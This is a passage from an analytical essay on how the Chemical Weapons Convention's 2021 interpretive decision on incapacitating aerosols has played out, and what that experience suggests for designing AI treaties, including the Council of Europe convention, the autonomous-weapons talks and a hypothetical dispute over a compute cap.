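In its 2022 report, which covers 2021, the US State Department said it was concerned that two of the objectors, Russia and Iran, were pursuing "pharmaceutical-based agents", a broader class that includes CNS-acting chemicals, for offensive purposes. That wording is weaker than the department's usual finding. The department certified both countries as violating the Convention, but on other grounds, such as Russia's use of novichok nerve agents and Iran's failure to declare chemical munitions that it had allegedly sent to Libya in 1987.

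The published evidence is most specific on Iran. The State Department says that two institutions under military control, Imam Hossein University and Malek Ashtar University of Technology, have studied sedating and memory-impairing chemicals since 2005, and that published Iranian papers discuss using such chemicals as weapons. One paper refers to the Moscow siege. In 2014 the chemistry department at Imam Hossein University tried to buy kilograms of medetomidine, a veterinary sedative, from Chinese exporters. The United States says that this amounted to more than 10,000 effective doses, far more than the stated research would need, and that the department had little record of veterinary or medical work. In December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the Shahid Meisami Group and its director over the testing and production of incapacitating agents.

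These reasons for suspicion all date from before the decision, so they cannot show whether it influenced Iran. According to the State Department's report, the two governments held no bilateral talks that year, and the report includes no Iranian response to the charge. Iran could use its position in the 2021 joint statement to defend police equipment, but not a weapon meant for war.

The State Department's public case on Russia consists of the 2002 siege, Russia's long opposition to the decision, and a 2018 Russian paper arguing that the Convention does not regulate police use of these aerosols. This evidence shows that Russia once had such a weapon and wants to keep its legal options open, but not that it has a current programme. The department leaves further details to a classified report. *The Russian Federation Case Study* (2022), also by Crowley and Dando, adds some later research that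 may be relevant, including a 2005 conference paper on modelling the use of a "calmative" in a building with hostages. Crowley and Dando sent questions to the Russian government and printed its October 2021 reply in full, but still complained of a lack of transparency. Lysogorskiy dismissed Western accusations about the novichok poisonings as unsubstantiated and did not address incapacitating agents.

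The case against China is weaker. The State Department says that scientists at a Chinese military institute have shown interest in military uses of these drugs, and it treats China's signature on the four-state joint statement as reinforcing its concerns. The signature adds little to the case, because a government can object to a majority vote for legal or political reasons without having anything to hide. China called off the meeting at which it and the United States might have discussed the matter.

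The accusations have continued. Shampaine (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine*, told the Executive Council that leaked Iranian documents described work on pharmaceutical-based agents for offensive purposes, and called on Iran to destroy its chemical weapons programme. She did not cite the 2021 decision, and did not need to, because the Convention has always banned chemical weapons for use in war. The decision would help only if Iran replied that the work was for its police.

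*The weaponisation of fentanyl* (2025), a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons, reports that Israel denounced an Iranian fentanyl programme at the Conference's November 2024 session and that two American institutes published similar accusations. The post accepts that states should look into the matter but finds the claim of a grave danger to other countries unsubstantiated. It also argues that governments have not used all of the Convention's procedures for resolving such suspicions.

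The same post claims that Russia rejects the general purpose criterion, regards only scheduled chemicals as banned, and so sees no duty to declare CNS-acting agents that it keeps for counter-terrorism. The claim that Russia rejects the criterion is hard to reconcile with the 2021 joint statement, in which Russia endorsed it by name. Russia could accept the criterion and still conclude that it need not declare these agents, by holding that counter-terrorism is law enforcement and that its chemicals suit that purpose.

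Iran may provide a direct test of the decision. *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a page of articles from the Washington think tank FDD, includes a February 2026 piece in which Andrea Stricker and Gregory Koblentz call for an investigation into accusations that Iran used chemical weapons on protesters. If investigators found a CNS-acting aerosol, the decision would matter a good deal, because a government would probably describe the policing of protests as law enforcement.

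### Scientific review and verification

The clearest follow-up has been on the instruction to keep the science under review. In its February 2023 report to that year's Review Conference, the Scientific Advisory Board recommended adding more data on CNS-acting chemicals to the OPCW's Central Analytical Database, which laboratories use to identify chemicals in samples. Arias agreed, and also wanted to know whether inspectors' equipment protected them well enough against these chemicals.

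Crowley and Dando say that the Board's 2023 report also recommended a temporary working group on the subject, the OPCW's usual way of having experts study a problem in depth. In 2024 the Board listed this only as a topic that "continue[s] to be considered", according to the OPCW (2024). A group on artificial intelligence started work in January 2025. In April 2025 the Board proposed a workshop on CNS-acting chemicals. This was one of seven topics that the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) suggested for the run-up to the next Review Conference. Arias named it as one of the three most useful in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). The working papers listed for the Board's 2026 session on the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page are about AI and chemical forensics.

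This is slow, but the scientific work seems less divisive than the law. The Board's members in 2025 included a Russian and a Chinese expert, though neither represents a government there. Arias reported that Swedish and Dutch defence laboratories were working on ways to detect CNS-acting chemicals, clean them up, and identify chemical markers that show which production route was used. The decision's effect on this work is hard to judge, because the Board had studied the subject for years before 2021 and illegal fentanyl gives governments a separate reason to fund such research.

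Better reference data would help most after an attack, when investigators with prompt samples should be able to identify the chemical in far less than the ten years it took in the Moscow case. Finding a hidden stock is harder, because routine inspections concentrate on scheduled chemicals and fentanyl is not one. Hospitals and drug companies also hold fentanyl legally, so an inspector who found some would still have to establish its intended use. The decision rules out aerosol use for law enforcement as a legitimate purpose, but it gives inspectors no new right to enter a site and question the owner.

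## How far the method would work for agreements on AI

Several writers have considered how treaties can keep up with new technology. Bolton and Zwijnenburg (2013) warned that the new Arms Trade Treaty, which restricts weapons sales, would "only be as watertight as states' interpretation of it" as robotics changed the arms industry. Crootof's *Jurisprudential space junk* addressed the general problem of treaties and new technologies, and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas has written on how AI may disrupt international law. The first two works predate the OPCW's 2021 decision, so they could not use it as a model. The rest of this section applies the OPCW's experience to AI by analogy and does not test an existing proposal.

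An article on the law and national security website Lawfare argues that arms control regimes "are failing to adapt" to new technology and that states need the political will to repair them. Interpreting an existing treaty is attractive because it takes less political will than negotiating a new one.

### What a rule based on purpose can absorb

The 2021 decision was not fast, though speed is the usual argument for applying interpretation to AI, which changes much faster than parliaments ratify treaties. The decision needed no ratification, but its sponsors still took 26 months to get from their first draft to the vote, and the vote came 19 years after the Moscow siege. The novichok listing, which used the annex procedure, took effect a little over two years after the Salisbury attack.

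The general purpose criterion does more to keep the Chemical Weapons Convention current, because it covers new chemicals without a vote. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board, illustrates why this matters. The group found that AI tools already help chemists find workable ways to make a molecule and predict its toxicity. Such tools could help the OPCW anticipate threats missing from the schedules, but they could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design a poison.

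Suppose someone uses one of these tools to design a nerve agent that no chemist has made. It isn't on any schedule, but it is a chemical weapon as soon as anyone makes it in order to poison people. Article I of the Convention also bans developing chemical weapons and helping others do so, which probably covers designing the molecule for that purpose. It would be a stretch to apply the criterion to the AI model itself, since a model is not a toxic chemical and most of its users want it for ordinary chemistry.

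Detection is harder. The working group warns that automated laboratories and remote access could change the "traditional indicators" of chemical weapons work, such as the presence of people with the right skills. Inspectors also mostly look for scheduled chemicals, so an AI-designed agent could be clearly illegal and still escape notice.

An AI treaty could copy the criterion by banning systems according to their intended use, which would cover techniques its drafters had never heard of. But purpose is a weaker test for AI than for chemicals. An inspector can compare the type and quantity of a chemical with its owner's stated purpose, and a tonne of nerve agent has no medical use. A trained model is a file that works equally well for research and for business, and it is very easy to copy. The developer's purpose during training, even if honest, is a poor guide to how somebody will use the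 model a year later.

### The Council of Europe's convention

One binding treaty on AI, usually called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, already has a procedure for interpretation. It is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU have signed, but China and Russia have not.

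The EU ratified the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in May 2026, and was still the only one to have done so in October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a wait of at least three months, so it cannot enter into force before 2027.

The exemptions in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI are at least as broad as the law enforcement exemption in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on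 systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

These words could lead to disputes. A government might say that scanning faces at a protest protects national security. A company might use a powerful model internally for a year and argue that it has not made the model available. Article 23(2)(c) allows the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's plenary body, to make "specific recommendations concerning the interpretation and application" of the text, so the Conference could recommend that internal use counts as use. The EU seems to expect such recommendations to matter, since it foresees "a major role" for the Conference in a recital published on EU Monitor, a website that tracks EU legislation.

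The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes these recommendations as "not legally binding in nature", though parties should take them into account in good faith. A state that disagreed with a recommendation could therefore consider it and decide not to follow it. This is weaker than the sponsors of the 2021 decision wanted, but it avoids the dispute that followed their vote, because nobody can plausibly say that the Conference of the Parties lacks the power to interpret the treaty or has secretly amended it.

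Article 23 does not set the majority needed for a recommendation. The parties must adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, so any party could refuse to agree unless the rules require consensus for recommendations too.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is harder to amend than the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Council's governing body, the Committee of Ministers, must approve an amendment, and then every party must accept it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention a state can let an amendment pass by abstaining, but under the AI convention a single party can block one indefinitely by failing to act. According to the explanatory report, the drafters intended this procedure mainly for minor changes and expected to make major ones through amending protocols.

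Parties can also update their own commitments, because under Article 3(1)(b) each declares how it will deal with private companies and may change that declaration at any time. The EU's declaration relies on its AI Act, so a change to that law will alter how the EU carries out the treaty, even if the other parties object. Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". Changing a declaration is much quicker than collective interpretation, but it allows the parties' commitments to diverge.

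### Consensus in the autonomous-weapons talks

The states with the most advanced technology may be the ones that object, and in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, each of them can block a decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

In 2023, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told an expert group to formulate, "by consensus", a set of elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). By then, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

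Seven states, including Brazil and Austria, asked the CCW's review conference in November 2026 to open negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that after a week of talks the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was weakened on the last night. The majority first proposed negotiating a binding protocol. This became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and at about 2 a.m. the draft still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 it no longer contained "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions", reportedly because Russia would not accept them. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and some of his account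 of the closed meeting is hearsay, but the result he describes matches what ABC News reported.

A voting rule might have changed this result. The 66 parties on the campaigners' list are 52% of the membership, well short of the 86 needed for two thirds. But the OPCW's rule ignores abstentions, so 66 votes would have been enough if no more than 33 parties voted no. The vote would only have opened negotiations, though, and Russia and the United States could have stayed outside any resulting protocol.

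The CCW also had no provision quite like the law-enforcement exemption for a majority to interpret, because none of its protocols deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Delegates did still argue about clarification, and Løvold reports that one draft would have had the new instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Calling the text a clarification had helped the majority at the OPCW avoid an amendment, but in Geneva the same idea limited what the majority could ask for.

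The 2021 majority included at least one major military power, the United States, which helped lead the campaign against fentanyl aerosols. On autonomous weapons, by contrast, campaigners accuse both the United States and Russia of blocking stronger language. A majority without either country would mostly be making rules for states that are further from having the weapons.

### A hypothetical dispute over a compute cap

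In a hypothetical case, one hundred states have a treaty that caps training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train an AI model, at 10²⁶ operations. The treaty exempts "safety research" but does not define it. State A begins a training run five times over the cap. It says nobody can learn to control models of that size without building one, and it also plans to let its ministries use the finished model for ordinary work.

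Other governments propose an understanding that a training run is not safety research if anyone will use the model for something else. Seventy states support it, eight oppose it and 22 abstain. Only three of the 100 states could train a model this large. Two of them, including State A, vote no, and the third votes yes.

Under an amendment rule like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the proposal needs a majority of all the parties and no votes against. It has 70 votes in favour, more than the 51 it needs, but any one of the eight votes against would defeat it. Even if the eight opponents had abstained, the amendment would not take effect until all 70 supporters had ratified it, and by then State A would probably have finished training.

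Consensus would avoid the delay of ratification, but State A can still block the text. Its diplomats would probably propose a weaker one, for example that states "should consider" how they will use models trained under the exemption. If the others accepted this, it would carry some legal weight as an agreement among all hundred parties, but State A could comply with it and still give the model to its ministries.

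Under the two-thirds rule, by contrast, the understanding passes, because the sponsors need 52 of the 78 votes cast and have 70. State A declares it void and continues training. As in the dispute over the 2021 decision, the general law of treaties does not bind State A to a reading that it has openly rejected, but the vote does not make State A's own reading correct. A court could conclude from the plan for the ministries that the training was never safety research.

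The understanding does restrain the 70 states that voted for it, because they would find it hard to claim the wider exemption later, but 69 of them could not have trained such a model anyway. The understanding's main practical use would be to help its supporters coordinate. Governments that had agreed on why State A was in breach could more easily refuse to sell it chips, and the third capable state might be the one that makes the chips.

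State A might then leave the treaty, and a government with a large AI industry might not join if 70 other states could narrow an exemption it relies on. The Chemical Weapons Convention is some evidence against this worry, because it has 193 parties despite its two-thirds rule, and China was still arguing its case inside the OPCW four years after losing the vote. But few governments saw knockout gas as important to their economies, so they had less to fear from an unwelcome interpretation.

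The vague exemption would also lead to accusations. State A could respond by accusing the capable state that voted yes of secretly selling the products of its own "safety research". The American charges against Iran and Russia over incapacitating chemicals show how long such claims can remain publicly unresolved. In the AI case, much of the evidence would be in a laboratory's access records and its plans for the model, which neither side would want to show to a rival.

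### Drafting choices

State A benefits from deadlock because the exemption stays open until the others narrow it. The drafters could reverse this by requiring approval before each exempt run, so that the cap would apply whenever states failed to agree. I expect this to matter more than the choice of voting rule. Competitors might refuse approval for genuine research, which is a reason to give the decision to an expert panel and let the applicant appeal.

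If the drafters of an AI agreement want its parties to interpret it by vote, they should grant that power expressly. The 2021 sponsors had to rely on a general power to take decisions, which left them open to the claim that they had exceeded their powers. The agreement that founded the World Trade Organization is a better model. Its Article IX(2) gives members the authority to adopt interpretations by a three-quarters majority of the whole membership, and forbids them to use that authority to undermine the amendment rules.

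An interpretive power also could not change the number in the compute cap. Even if better methods let developers build the same model with a tenth of the compute, a cap of 10²⁶ could not honestly be interpreted as 10²⁵. The number belongs in an annex with a quick procedure for changes, like the one the OPCW used for novichoks.

The required majority should take account of which states have the technology, as well as how many states are in favour. Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a useful precedent. It allows the parties to tighten their limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. An AI treaty could require two thirds of all parties and a majority of those able to train models above the cap. In the invented case the understanding would fail, since two of the three capable states opposed it.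 If State A were the only one of the three opposed, the understanding would pass, so the capable states could block it together but not individually.

The treaty also has to settle what happens to a state that votes no. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol bind every party, including those that voted against them. An AI treaty could instead let dissenters opt out within, say, 90 days, which would at least show which states had accepted each interpretation. But State A, the one state whose conduct the others wanted to change, could then opt out. For a compute cap, interpretations should bind every party after a period of notice, and a state that cannot accept one should have to withdraw openly from the treaty. Some governments will refuse to join on those terms. However, less demanding terms do not guarantee quick acceptance. The Council of Europe chose such terms for its AI treaty, which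 had only one ratification two years after it opened.

Scientific reviews would need to happen much more often than every five years, the minimum in the 2021 decision. The OPCW's working group on AI concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient". The experts should address factual questions, as they did at the OPCW, such as whether State A could run the same experiments on a model below the cap, or whether it could keep the finished model from other users. Governments would still have to decide how much risk the research is worth.

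Finally, someone has to decide whether an interpretation has gone too far. Article 29 of the Framework Convention leaves parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and does not require them to go to court. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for advisory opinions, but a single party cannot request one. An AI treaty could let any party take a contested interpretation to a court whose judgment binds both sides. This would help prevent the majority from amending the treaty under the guise of interpreting it, and would also protect the majority from a state that called every decision it lost unlawful. The court would also have to work quickly. Australia's whaling case against Japan took almost four years, but a training run can finish in months, so the judges would need the power to order a pause while they heard the case.
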